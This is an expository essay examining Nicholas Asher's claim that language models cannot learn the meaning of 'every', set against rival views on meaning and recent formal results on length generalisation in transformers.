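# Nicholas Asher on whether large language models understand meaning

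## What Asher counts as understanding, and how he differs from Bender and Koller

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of the words so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with some further training in conversation. Linguists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a network trained in this way can understand what sentences mean. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, about half of the language-processing researchers who answered a 2022 survey thought that a system trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Nicholas Asher is a sceptic, but his objection concerns logic, whereas most sceptics object that language models have no contact with the world.

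Asher works in formal semantics, which uses logic to study meaning, and especially on how sentences fit together in texts and conversations. According to his online CV from ANITI, an artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse, he received his doctorate in philosophy from Yale in 1982 and taught philosophy and linguistics at the University of Texas at Austin until 2006. He is now emeritus research director of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, at the IRIT laboratory in Toulouse, and has also been ANITI's scientific director. His claims about language models come from papers written with colleagues, so they are not his alone. The central paper is *Limits for learning with Language Models* (2023), by Asher, Bhar and colleagues.

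### Meaning as what follows

Formal semanticists usually start from a sentence's truth conditions, the situations in which it would be true. They represent each possible situation precisely as a structure, which consists of objects, their properties, and the relations between them. "Socrates is a man" is true in a structure if the object that "Socrates" names is one of the men in it.

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every structure in which the first is true. Asher and colleagues give the example "Socrates is a man", which entails that Socrates is human, mortal and an adult, and also that someone is a man. The last conclusion follows from the form of the sentence alone, but the others follow only if one excludes structures that contain, say, immortal men. The choice of structures therefore already depends on some of the meaning of "man".

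A sentence's truth conditions and its entailments determine each other. If sentences A and B are true in exactly the same structures, then whatever holds in every structure where A is true also holds in every structure where B is true, and vice versa, so A and B entail the same things. Conversely, if A and B entail the same things, then B entails A, because A entails itself, and by the same reasoning A entails B. A and B are therefore true in exactly the same structures. This is why Asher and colleagues can hold that the full set of entailments of "Socrates is a man" captures what it means for Socrates to be a man and, indirectly, what "man" means.

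Their standard for understanding follows from equating a sentence's meaning with its entailments. On this view, someone who cannot draw the inferences does not understand the sentence, and someone who cannot use a word in correct reasoning does not really know what it means.

Knowing which words tend to follow which is different from knowing a sentence's truth conditions. *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering* (Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper that Asher co-wrote, illustrates this with the text "a blue car is in front of a red house" and the question of whether the car was red. A system that relies on association may answer yes because the text contains the word "red". Sentences with the same truth conditions can also have different likely continuations. "If we do this, 2/3 of the population will be saved"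 has the same truth conditions as "If we do this, 1/3 of the population will die", but people are likely to follow the first by discussing how to carry out the plan and the second by looking for another plan.

It is less clear how much a speaker must grasp to meet the standard. It could require only drawing correct inferences, or it could require having the notion of entailment itself, which refers to every possible structure. Asher and colleagues require the notion itself, and argue that a true grasp of entailment requires understanding "every" over infinite domains. But Kurt Gödel proved around 1930 that a finite list of rules yields every valid inference in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "not" and "if". A reasoner who applied those rules without error could therefore reach all the right conclusions without considering any structures. The weaker requirement seems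 the better test of a speaker, since most competent speakers have never heard of structures, but Asher's argument about "every" relies on the stronger one.

### Why reasoning belongs to language

Many researchers would separate reasoning from language, in which case a language model's logical mistakes would not be evidence about how well it understands words. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) distinguish formal linguistic competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to accomplish things in the world. They class logical reasoning as functional. They point to a network in the human brain that supports language processing but not logical or social reasoning, and they say language models have been very successful at formal competence but less consistent at functional competence.

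Asher and colleagues reject the division. They argue that a lot of inference rests on linguistic content rather than on mathematics or facts about the world. A robot ordered to tighten every screw of a door, or to stop drilling immediately if some condition holds, has to work out what to do from the meanings of "every", "immediately" and "if". They conclude that connecting a language model to outside sources of knowledge will not fix the deficit, because the deficit is in the notions that connect the parts of a sentence.

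The distinction between formal and functional competence is hard to apply to words like "every". *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) places lexical semantics, the meanings of individual words, on the formal side, so "every" should belong there. But if the meaning of "every" lies in the inferences it supports, fully mastering the word requires some logical inference, which falls on the functional side. The brain evidence cannot settle this, because it concerns where processing happens, not whether a person who had lost the capacity for logical inference would still know what "every" means.

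### The octopus

The best-known argument against understanding in language models, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), predates Asher's main paper by three years and starts from a different idea of meaning. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what people are trying to get across or bring about by speaking. They write this relation as M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs that each join an expression e to an intent i it can be used to convey. Understanding is recovering i from e. Between expressions and intents they place conventional meaning, which stays constant across all of an expression's uses and must be open to interpretation, for instance by testing it for truth against the world. Both kinds of meaning connect language to something outside language, which a text alone does not supply.

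In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are on separate uninhabited islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands. In time it learns to predict B's replies to A with great accuracy, and it notices that certain words appear in similar contexts. Then it gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

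The octopus manages small talk, which requires only coherent text. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build the catapult. But B often replied "Cool idea, great job!" to such messages, so the octopus sends that, and A is content because A supplies all the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who grabs some sticks and begs for a way to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus cannot give a useful answer, because doing so requires mapping words onto real things, along with reasoning and creative thinking.

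The bear example turned out to be a poor forecast of what systems trained on text could write. When Bender and Koller tried A's plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot will offer sensible advice. Their argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests, since it covers only systems trained solely to predict strings. They exempt systems whose training includes pictures, or examples in which people have marked which sentences entail which. Their point about reference is harder to dismiss, because however long the octopus listened, it could not pick out the coconut from a row of objects.

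### Where the two arguments part

Asher and colleagues write that their arguments "go beyond" Bender and Koller's. They agree that denotation, what a word stands for, is very important for many expressions. But the meaning of logical words such as "every", "not" and "if", which don't stand for physical objects, lies in what follows from the sentences they occur in.

Entailments, unlike physical objects, could be present in text. To show how, Asher and colleagues use strings to describe structures. For example, "Object 1 is blue, object 2 is not blue" describes a structure with two objects. If ‖φ‖ is the set of all strings describing structures in which the sentence φ is true, then a text Γ entails φ exactly when ‖Γ‖ ⊆ ‖φ‖, that is, when every string describing a structure that fits Γ also describes one that fits φ. This makes entailment a relation between sets of strings, and language models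 process strings. Chaturvedi and colleagues had already drawn the hopeful conclusion that a language model would have mastered entailment if it learned the right probabilities over the right strings and so could tell consistent texts from inconsistent ones.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes another way this could be possible, using a test that Merrill and colleagues devised in 2022. The test assumes speakers who avoid saying anything false, uninformative or redundant. Such speakers seldom follow a sentence with one that it already entails, which affects how often sentences occur together. From enough of their text, one could calculate which sentences entail which. Real speakers don't follow these rules as strictly, so the result is about what text could contain.

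Bender and Koller argue that the training data lacks the signal a learner would need, however much text it had, but Asher and colleagues argue that a learner could miss the signal even if the text contained it. They offer a proof that training by prediction cannot yield the full meaning of "every".

Solving one problem therefore does not solve the other. If the octopus came ashore, watched A and B at work and handled the coconuts, it would have grounding, a connection between words and things, and the octopus argument would no longer apply. But seeing many ripe coconuts would not teach it what follows from "every coconut is ripe" when there are far more coconuts than it has seen. A language model trained on pictures as well as text is in the same position. Conversely, an octopus that reasoned perfectly but had never left the sea floor would satisfy Asher on the logical words and still be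 unable to find a coconut. Asher's later work keeps the two issues separate. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) ask whether finite examples can determine a rule, and they expressly distinguish that question from critiques about grounding.

Asher and colleagues understate Bender and Koller's argument in one respect. They summarise it as the objection that language models consider only form and not denotation, but Bender and Koller define meaning in terms of intents, and denotation is only part of that. Someone who remarks that it is cold in here, hoping that somebody will shut the window, conveys a wish that the sentence does not entail. Asher's standard is less demanding than Bender and Koller's on this point.

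### The defence from inferential role

A common defence of language models is that meaning does not depend on reference. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that "justice" has no object one could point to and that "perpetual motion machine" could not have one. A postage stamp could be made of clear glass or, among intelligent ants, of pheromones. It is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. This view is called conceptual role theory, and it holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Text is full of clues to those relations because people who had the concepts wrote it. Bender and Koller's octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like, but it has other parts.

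This is a serious reply to Bender and Koller, whose story takes the importance of reference for granted. Another is the suggestion that language models inherit reference from the community whose texts they learn from, much as people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without perceptual contact with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* credits this suggestion to Mandelkern and Linzen. Neither reply has much force against Asher, because he already judges understanding by inference. Piantadosi and Hill even treat logical words as he does, holding that a symbol AND means conjunction only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. They consider it an empirical question whether a language model has learned such a symbol, and the answer so far is a "promising, partial affirmative" in their view.

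Asher disagrees with Piantadosi and Hill mainly over whether partial understanding is enough. Piantadosi and Hill think that concepts grow richer by degrees; people meant something by "water" long before they knew it was H₂O. This is convincing for "water" but less so for "every", since a word that covers only the first hundred objects doesn't mean "every". People also make mistakes with "every", though. Piantadosi and Hill mention that people tend to let their beliefs about the subject matter influence their formal reasoning, a tendency that larger language models reproduce more closely. If such mistakes show that a language model doesn't understand the word, Asher needs to explain why they don't show the same about people.

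Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts the debate into five positions. One denies that language models have any semantics. Another grants them inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, but no reference. The other three add reference but disagree about its source: internal maps of the world, membership in a chain of speakers, or training on human feedback, which would limit reference to chatbots. Søgaard defends a sixth position, that all language models have reference through both internal maps and chains of speakers. He finds it odd to deny them inferential semantics, because they match or beat people on tests of entailment and synonymy and are generally too small to have memorised all their training text.

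Asher fits none of the five comfortably. He denies language models a large part of inferential semantics, but not because he thinks they are all syntax. He differs from Søgaard largely in setting a higher standard. For Søgaard, inferential semantics is a broad map of concepts with recognisable relations between them, and he allows that WordNet, a database of word relations, could count as such a map. WordNet records that a car is a kind of vehicle, which is what one needs to infer that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. But it contains no procedure for working out what follows from "not every car was sold", so a system can meet Søgaard's standard without meeting Asher's.

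Asher and colleagues concede much of what Søgaard has in mind. They hold that a finite sample can settle what many nouns, adjectives and verbs apply to, and that what language models can learn about these words probably captures their meaning or comes very close. They also expect models to succeed at translation and summarising, within limits on length, because those tasks may call for a good continuation without any logical inference. The concession is in tension with the example "Socrates is a man". If the meaning of "man" lies in the full set of entailments, and language models do not grasp entailment, they should not fully grasp the meaning of "man" either. The claim must then be that they come "very close", which is plausible enough for saying who is a man but less so for reasoning about all men.

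### Evidence from inside language models

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue in detail that language models do understand. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they draw on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations in a trained network. They sort the evidence into levels, beginning with concepts. In the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of internal activity that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and to pictures of it. When they set this activity to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

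The next level is tracking the state of a world. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained only on transcripts of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers could read what was on each of the 64 squares from its internal activity, and when they altered that internal record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The highest level is grasping a principle, such as addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. A small network first memorised its training examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on sums it had never seen rose sharply to nearly 100 per cent. It had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, which handles the wrap-around automatically.

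The bridge example falls within what Asher concedes. The Othello result is more interesting because the network's internal board is very nearly a structure in the logician's sense, with objects and their properties, and the network's moves depend on it. The modular addition result shows that such training can do more than fill a table of memorised cases. But the Othello board has only 64 squares, and there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, so neither result covers the unlimited domains on which Asher's argument about "every" rests.

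Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms running in parallel in language models, with sound ones alongside shortcuts, and do not claim that the models understand in all cases. In one of their examples, researchers located a circuit that correctly processes the form of syllogisms, but found that mechanisms sensitive to content override it. The language model is less likely to conclude that some apples are institutions, from the premises that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, than to conclude that all apples are fruits from true premises. The comparison is imperfect because the first inference, unlike the second, is valid only if there are apples. Even so, the circuit counts against the idea that language models learn only which words follow which. By Asher's standard the circuit is not enough, because a speaker who knows what "all" means has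 to reason correctly with it, and a circuit overridden by content does not ensure that.

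## The argument that language models cannot learn "every"

Asher and colleagues build their proof about "every" around the sentence "Every object is blue". Structures are again strings, such as "a1 is blue, a2 is not blue, a3 is blue". With ten objects, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings, and the sentence is true in only one of them. On this approach, knowing what "every" means is being able to sort strings of any length by whether the sentence is true in them.

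A hypothesis about "every" is a rule for which strings to accept. The correct hypothesis accepts only strings in which all the objects are blue. One rival accepts any string in which the first ten objects are blue. The two agree on all strings of up to ten objects and can differ only on longer ones, so no amount of training on strings of ten or fewer objects can distinguish them.

With a fixed number of objects, a list can replace "every": a1 is blue, a2 is blue, and so on up to a10. But someone who understands "every" only as this list will misunderstand it when there is an eleventh object, because the list can be true even if not every object is blue. This is why Asher and colleagues require a learner to sort infinitely long strings as well as finite ones.

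### Two assumptions about the learner

Asher and colleagues say that a language model has effectively learned a hypothesis h if, after a finite amount of training, every string in h has a probability given h above a threshold α, and no other string does. The threshold must also be higher than the probability before training. In symbols, μ(s|h) > α > μ₀(s|h) if and only if the string s is in h, where μ₀ is the probability before training and μ the probability after it. They argue that a model cannot learn "every" in this sense under either of two assumptions.

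One assumption is that a string's probability shrinks as the string gets longer. A language model calculates that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the string's steps. Suppose the model has learned the pattern well and gives each further "is blue" a probability of 0.99. A string of 100 blue objects then has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. If the threshold α is 0.5, the string drops below it at the 69th object, even though everything in it is still blue, and with a lower threshold the same thing happens at a later object.

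The alternative assumption is that the learner starts with a maximum-entropy prior, which has no preference among hypotheses. If a language model is trained on strings of ten objects and three more objects are added, each of which may or may not be blue, then an all-blue string of ten has 2³ = 8 possible extensions. For each extension, there is a hypothesis that counts it as a case of "every". All eight hypotheses fit the training data equally well, so a learner with no preference gives each a probability of 1/8. With twenty extra objects, the correct hypothesis would get a probability of less than one in a million.

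Asher and colleagues also infer that every language model has a length limit. If an infinite string makes "Every object is blue" false, the first counterexample occurs at some finite point. A language model that could correctly sort strings of every finite length would detect that counterexample, and so would have mastered the infinite case too. Since they have argued that no language model can master the infinite case, they conclude that each one must fail at some finite length. They expect smaller models to have lower limits in general, but hold that even the largest models have one.

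### Beyond "every"

The general theorem uses the Borel hierarchy, which ranks sets of infinite strings. The lowest level contains properties that one can always check by reading a finite opening stretch of the string. Properties at higher levels combine infinitely many properties from the level below. One can picture the ranking by imagining someone who reads an infinite string from the start and asks which properties they could ever confirm or rule out.

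| Property of the string | Level | Verdicts a reader could reach |
|---|---|---|
| The first three objects are blue | Δ⁰₁ | True or false, after three objects |
| Every object is blue | Π⁰₁ | Only false, at the first counterexample |
| Some object is blue | Σ⁰₁ | Only true, at the first blue object |
| However far one reads, another blue object follows | Π⁰₂ | Neither |

Asher and colleagues argue that a language model can learn only properties on the lowest level, and only if its training strings are long enough to settle them. "Every" is just above that level. Earlier work by Asher and others places coherence in a conversation higher, at Π⁰₂. For example, a requirement that every question eventually gets an answer is at this level because an open question may still be answered later and new ones may always come up. Some measures of success in a debate, such as having more unrefuted attacks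 than one's opponent, are at Π⁰₃. The theorem would also cover "always", "never", "if" and "because", whose meanings involve "every" in some way.

However, the hierarchy is a doubtful guide to what is hard to learn. It ranks properties by whether a finite amount of reading can confirm or refute them, which has little to do with how complicated the rule is. For example, the rule for "every" can be written in one line, yet it is a level higher than an arbitrary list of a million acceptable openings, which a learner would have to memorise in full and which is on the lowest level.

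### The tests of 2023

Asher and colleagues backed up the theory with small tests. They took BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in missing words, and trained them further on conversational questions and answers. A typical text was "The car is blue. The house is red", followed by the question of whether everything was blue.

BERT-large got all five true cases right and all five false cases wrong, with only two objects in each case. RoBERTa-large got all nine true cases right but only 4 of the 53 false ones: 1 of 1 with two objects, 2 of 3 with three, 1 of 4 with four, and none with five to ten.

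These scores show that neither system handled "every" reliably, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. BERT-large did no better than a system that always answers yes, and a failure with two objects can hardly be due to the length of the string. RoBERTa-large does get worse as the number of objects grows, but the evidence for this decline is only eight cases with two to four objects. Both systems also fill gaps, whereas the argument from shrinking probabilities is about language models that build a string step by step.

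The examples from GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT date from January 2023, and Asher and colleagues call them anecdotal. The models' answers changed from day to day, though the researchers repeated each type of example many times. In one example, three men wear a blue beret, a pink bonnet and a blue baseball cap. Asked whether all the hats were blue, GPT-3.5 said no, only one was, and then correctly identified the beret as a blue hat. Its "no" was right, so it miscounted the blue hats rather than misapplying "all".

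The ChatGPT example is more relevant. A shirt has blue bears, snails, guitars, rabbits and stars, and fifteen hearts whose colour isn't stated, and ChatGPT said that everything on it was blue. It also accepted the classic fallacy "If p then q. q, therefore p" as a valid argument. When asked for five sentences ending in "house", it managed two, and GPT-3.5 managed one. These results are now dated, and later tests of quantifiers by Asher's group are better designed.

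### Probability is not confidence in an answer

The argument from shrinking probabilities confuses how likely a string is with how sure one can be about it. If a coin toss decides the colour of each of 100 objects, any resulting string has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰, yet anyone who reads it can say whether everything is blue. A test of how a language model classifies a string should supply the string, ask whether everything is blue and measure the probability of "yes". The multiplication that makes longer strings less likely does not force that probability down. Asher and colleagues ask the question this way in their own tests.

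Their definition also rules out sentences whose meaning they count as learnable. "The first object is blue" is on the lowest level of the hierarchy. With twelve objects, 2,048 strings make it true. The probabilities of these strings cannot add up to more than 1, so they average less than 0.0005. As the number of objects grows, the average falls below any fixed threshold, so by this test nobody could learn what the sentence means.

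Asher and colleagues don't fully support even the claim about shrinkage. They point out that a string's probability decreases with each step, but a number can decrease forever without getting close to zero. If a language model gives successive steps the probabilities 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, the product approaches 1/2 and never drops below it. In a real network, the probability per step may well level off at around 0.99, in which case the product does approach zero, but then the coin-toss objection still applies.

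### A preference for simple rules

The maximum-entropy argument is better, because its conclusion follows if the learner has no preferences at all. But such a learner would hardly learn anything. To apply "every" to a finite string, one only has to read from left to right and remember whether an object that isn't blue has appeared yet, which takes one bit. This procedure works for ten objects or ten million. By the reasoning that Asher and colleagues use for the length limit, a learner that follows it has also mastered the infinite case. So the question is whether a learner would settle on this procedure after seeing only short strings.

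A mild preference for simple rules is enough to learn "every". Suppose a learner gives half its initial weight to "every object is blue" and spreads the other half over rival rules of the form "the first k objects are blue", with 1/4 for k = 1, 1/8 for k = 2, and so on. Training on strings of up to ten objects eliminates all the rivals with k below 10. The remaining rivals have a combined weight of 1/1,024, so the learner assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to the correct rule, which covers strings of every length. If "every" had started with a weight of only one in a thousand, training on strings of up to twenty objects would have produced about the same probability.

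Asher and colleagues themselves use a restriction of this sort in the other half of their theorem, which shows that language models can learn properties on the lowest level. There they limit the hypotheses in advance to ones that the first few items in a string are enough to settle. Without that limit, "the first object is blue" would have countless alternatives that differ from it only on longer strings, and a learner with no preferences could not choose between them either.

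They describe maximum-entropy priors as usual for language models that generate text step by step. An untrained network may well spread its probability fairly evenly over the possible next words. But the proof needs a different assumption, that every possible way of sorting strings gets equal weight.

People also learn "every" from a finite number of cases. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of observed cases logically guarantees the next one, and if the theorem showed only that, it would apply to humans as well. Asher and colleagues reply in a footnote that, unlike Hume, they use particular features of language models, and that a finite limit on what can be learned goes beyond the usual Humean conclusions. That describes the theorem fairly, but the particular features are the two assumptions. If those fail, the argument is left with only Hume's problem, which applies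 to humans too.

They concede much of this in their list of limitations. They call their assumptions about learning "rather mild" but do not know whether their claims would hold under different ones. They also say they have not explored ways to restrict the hypotheses, and that ideally the meaning of "every" would come with a reduced set. Linguists have long proposed such restrictions on what words like "every" and "most" can mean in any human language. The theorem is therefore best read as a conditional claim that a learner cannot learn "every" from examples if it starts without any preference for simple rules.

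*On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) already gave some evidence that training by prediction can produce rules that hold beyond the training lengths. It describes small networks that learned to predict which characters may come next in strings of up to about 50 characters. The LSTMs among them, which read from left to right and update a memory as they go, remained perfectly accurate on longer strings in all seven of a standard set of artificial languages. One of the seven consists of strings of only 1s, the counterpart of "everything is blue". Success in that language is weak evidence on its own, because the networks never saw a counterexample and only had to learn that a 1 may follow. But the LSTMs also succeeded at the harder task of tracking whether a symbol had occurred an even number of times. Transformers, the kind of network behind nearly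 all current language models, scored zero on longer strings in that task.

### When transformers generalise to longer inputs

Since then, researchers have worked out in some detail which rules a transformer can carry over from short inputs to long ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, study an idealised learner. It picks a transformer that is about as simple as possible among those that process correctly every input up to half the maximum length. Simplicity here means few layers, low numerical precision, small weights and little attention between distant positions.

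They prove that, once the maximum length is large enough, this learner's choice is also correct on the longer half, provided that the rule can be expressed in C-RASP, a language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. The proof works because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many procedures to choose from. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, so a large enough maximum length rules them all out.

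"Everything is blue" qualifies, since the program only has to check that the number of objects that are not blue is zero. So a transformer can learn "every" from finite examples if its training favours simple solutions in roughly this way. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual way of setting a network's initial weights does favour such solutions, at least for attention between distant positions.

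Some one-bit rules are harder. In one task, the bit can be switched on and off repeatedly, and the model must say which way it was last switched. No C-RASP program of the relevant kind can do this, and the transformers that Huang and colleagues trained failed to generalise on it. "Every" is easier because the bit changes at most once. After the first counterexample, nothing later in the string can make the sentence true again.

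They trained transformers on 17 simple artificial languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 languages for which a suitable program exists and failed on the other four. Members of Asher's own group later got a similar result for "every". Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, found that small transformers judged it correctly on sequences much longer than those in training, as long as the numbers in them stayed within the usual range.

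This is good evidence against the claim that training by prediction makes "every" unlearnable, but it does not show that any particular chatbot has learned it. The transformers in these experiments were small and trained for a single task. The idealised learner sees every possible short input and fits all of them perfectly, and Huang and colleagues do not say how long the training inputs must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) estimates that length for transformers with one or two layers, under some restrictions.

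In general, no such estimate exists. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can work out, from the size of a C-RASP program, how long the training strings must be to identify it with certainty. This holds even for programs that correspond to two-layer transformers. If the transformer rounds its numbers inside the attention mechanism, as real hardware does, a bound exists but grows exponentially with the transformer's size. It grows this fast because a rule like "everything is blue, or there are at least 65,536 objects" takes only slightly longer to write down than "everything is blue", yet the two rules agree on every string of fewer than 65,536 objects.

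This supports part of what Asher and colleagues say. Their abstract concludes that language models will operate "without formal guarantees" on tasks that require entailment, and no finite run of successes can prove that a network has the right rule for all lengths. Yang and colleagues add that in practice transformers always get worse at some point, for instance after generalising from 40 symbols to 500. Bigger networks don't necessarily help. Yang and colleagues cite an older experiment in which networks with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit addition, could not add 20-digit numbers. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that language models cannot learn "every". A model could have exactly the right rule without anyone being able to prove it from its answers.

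There is also a more mundane reason to expect a length limit. A transformer's attention mechanism scores each item in the input, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that, if the scores stay within a fixed range, each item's weight must shrink in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows.

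This matters for "every" because a single counterexample makes the statement false. Suppose the one red object in a list scores 5 points higher than each blue one, so that its weight is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as large as each of theirs. It gets about 94 per cent of the attention in a list of ten objects but about 1.5 per cent in a list of 10,000, where the network may easily miss it.

The remedy is to make attention sharper as the input grows. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports a test on tables of cards in which a sharpness setting tuned for 8 cards failed from 48 cards onwards, and one tuned for 32 failed from 256. When the researchers adjusted the sharpness with the logarithm of the number of competing pairs, the answers were right at every size they tried, up to 364 cards. Huang and colleagues build a similar adjustment into the transformers in their theory, so their guarantee does not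 automatically extend to transformers without it. Changing the network can raise or remove a length limit caused by diluted attention, and the network can still be trained by prediction.

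## Whether finite examples can teach a rule

The 2023 theorem depends on assumptions about how a language model learns. In October 2026, Asher, Barman and a third colleague published a position paper that starts instead from a philosophical puzzle. They think that language models put into practice Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that an expression's meaning lies in how people use it, because a model learns a word only from the contexts in which it occurs. But Saul Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein in a 1982 book, argued that past use never settles which rule a speaker is following. Asher and his colleagues conclude that a high benchmark score does not show that a model has learned a rule, even if some of the test cases are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training data.

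### Plus and quus

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

- x quus y = x + y if x and y are both below 57
- x quus y = 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both addition and the sceptic's alternative function. The sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 add up to 125, but asks which fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. Replying that you add by counting does not help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

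Quus resembles the rival rule "the first ten objects are blue", but Kripke's puzzle differs from Hume's. Hume asked how anyone could know what comes next, whereas Kripke asked what makes one answer right, which would be a puzzle even for somebody who knew everything about the speaker's past. Barman and colleagues insist on this difference but then ignore it when they conclude that we "should not expect" language models to have learned to follow rules from finite use. That is a prediction about behaviour, and it doesn't follow from Kripke's argument. A learner with a mild preference for simple rules would choose plus over quus, since quus takes longer to state, and would therefore answer 125, even though the sceptic could still deny that anything makes that answer correct.

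### Replies to the sceptic

One reply is that you mean addition if you are disposed to give the sum, even for numbers you have never seen. This seems to suit a language model, since its weights fix how it responds to any prompt short enough for it to process. Barman and colleagues ask in response how you know that you have a plus disposition and not a quus disposition, but that question only concerns what one can know. Kripke made the better objection that people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions fixed meaning, someone who regularly forgot to carry would be computing a different function correctly, and so would a network that adds properly up to 20 digits and goes wrong after that.

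Another reply is that one can build in a bias towards the right rule. Barman and colleagues accept that one can program a transformer with a particular procedure, but say this does not give it a general ability to learn new rules. They are right about a bias made for addition, but a preference for simplicity is not tied to any particular rule.

One can also appeal to learning in the limit. For example, a learner can assume that every number in a sequence is positive until it sees a negative one. It changes its answer at most once and is right from some point on, though it may never know that it has reached that point. Barman and colleagues object that this assumes "positive" keeps its meaning as the sequence grows, which the sceptic doubts. The objection is sound, but it applies to every learner, including people. Their formal result also assumes that a learner finds different continuations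 outside its training range about equally likely, which is close to the no-preference assumption of 2023. They mistakenly equate learning in the limit with ordinary computability. A learner who assumes that a program will run forever, and changes that answer only if the program stops, is eventually right about every program, yet Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide which programs stop.

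Kripke's own answer was that you count as meaning addition if your community accepts your answers and corrects you when you go wrong. Barman and colleagues say that a language model under test is checked only against recorded judgements about a fixed set of cases. This is true of a benchmark but not of a chatbot, which people correct both in training and in conversation. Barman and colleagues also point out that a community's practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't explain what ability produces them.

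### Abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues propose that the missing ability has two parts, abstraction and recursion. Abstraction replaces the particulars of a case with variables. A learner who sees that one set a is contained in another set b can move to the general scheme P ⊆ Q, which gives the meaning of "every P is Q". Recursion applies a finite procedure to its own results, without limit. Starting from 0 and repeatedly taking the next number generates all the natural numbers, and column-by-column addition then works for numbers of any length.

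This does not answer the sceptic. P ⊆ Q means everything in P is also in Q, so the scheme uses "every" to explain "every", and a sceptic who can reinterpret "count" can also reinterpret "next number". Barman and colleagues propose abstraction and recursion as what an account based purely on use lacks, and leave implementation to future work. Their proposal makes more sense as an experimentally testable hypothesis about which abilities let a learner go beyond its examples.

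### Functions learned from a prompt

The expectation that networks fail outside their training range comes partly from earlier experiments by Asher's group on in-context learning, in which a network picks up a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. In *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) trained over 30 small transformers on prompts that list points on a line f(x) = ax + b and end with a new x, for which the network has to predict f(x). Two points are enough to work out a and b exactly.

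In training, a, b and x came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On new lines from the same distribution, the average squared error of an 18-layer network rounded to zero. When the researchers drew a and b from a distribution ten times as wide, the error rose to 64.6. Always answering zero would have given an error of about 199, but averaging the three nearest points in the prompt gave 4.0. The networks also never predicted above or below certain "boundary values", which were often near the extremes of their training data. Training on a wider range moved these limits outwards but made the predictions less precise.

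Naim, Bolte and Asher looked for the causes in a follow-up, *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025). For straight lines, widening the range of a and b tenfold raised the transformer's squared error from 0.000009 to 27, while least squares, the textbook way of fitting a line, stayed exact. They proved that a normalisation step just before the output keeps every prediction within fixed bounds, but networks trained without this step still failed, with an error of 36. Attention was also a problem, because the first layer effectively used fewer than two items in the prompt when the new x came from a range nine times as wide as in training. Spreading the attention more evenly did not fix the failure either.

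These networks produce each answer as a single number, so a bound on the output limits how large the answer can be. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time and can write a number of any size using only the digits 0 to 9. The theorem about bounds therefore does not directly apply to it.

The work on quantifiers is closer to Asher's main concern. Naim and colleagues trained small transformers to evaluate whether "Every number in the sequence is positive" was true, and the models made mistakes when one of the numbers was unusually large. In one example, the number 70 received nearly all the attention, and the network classified the whole sequence as positive. The same network classified single large numbers as positive or negative without any mistakes, so the failure was in combining information across the sequence.

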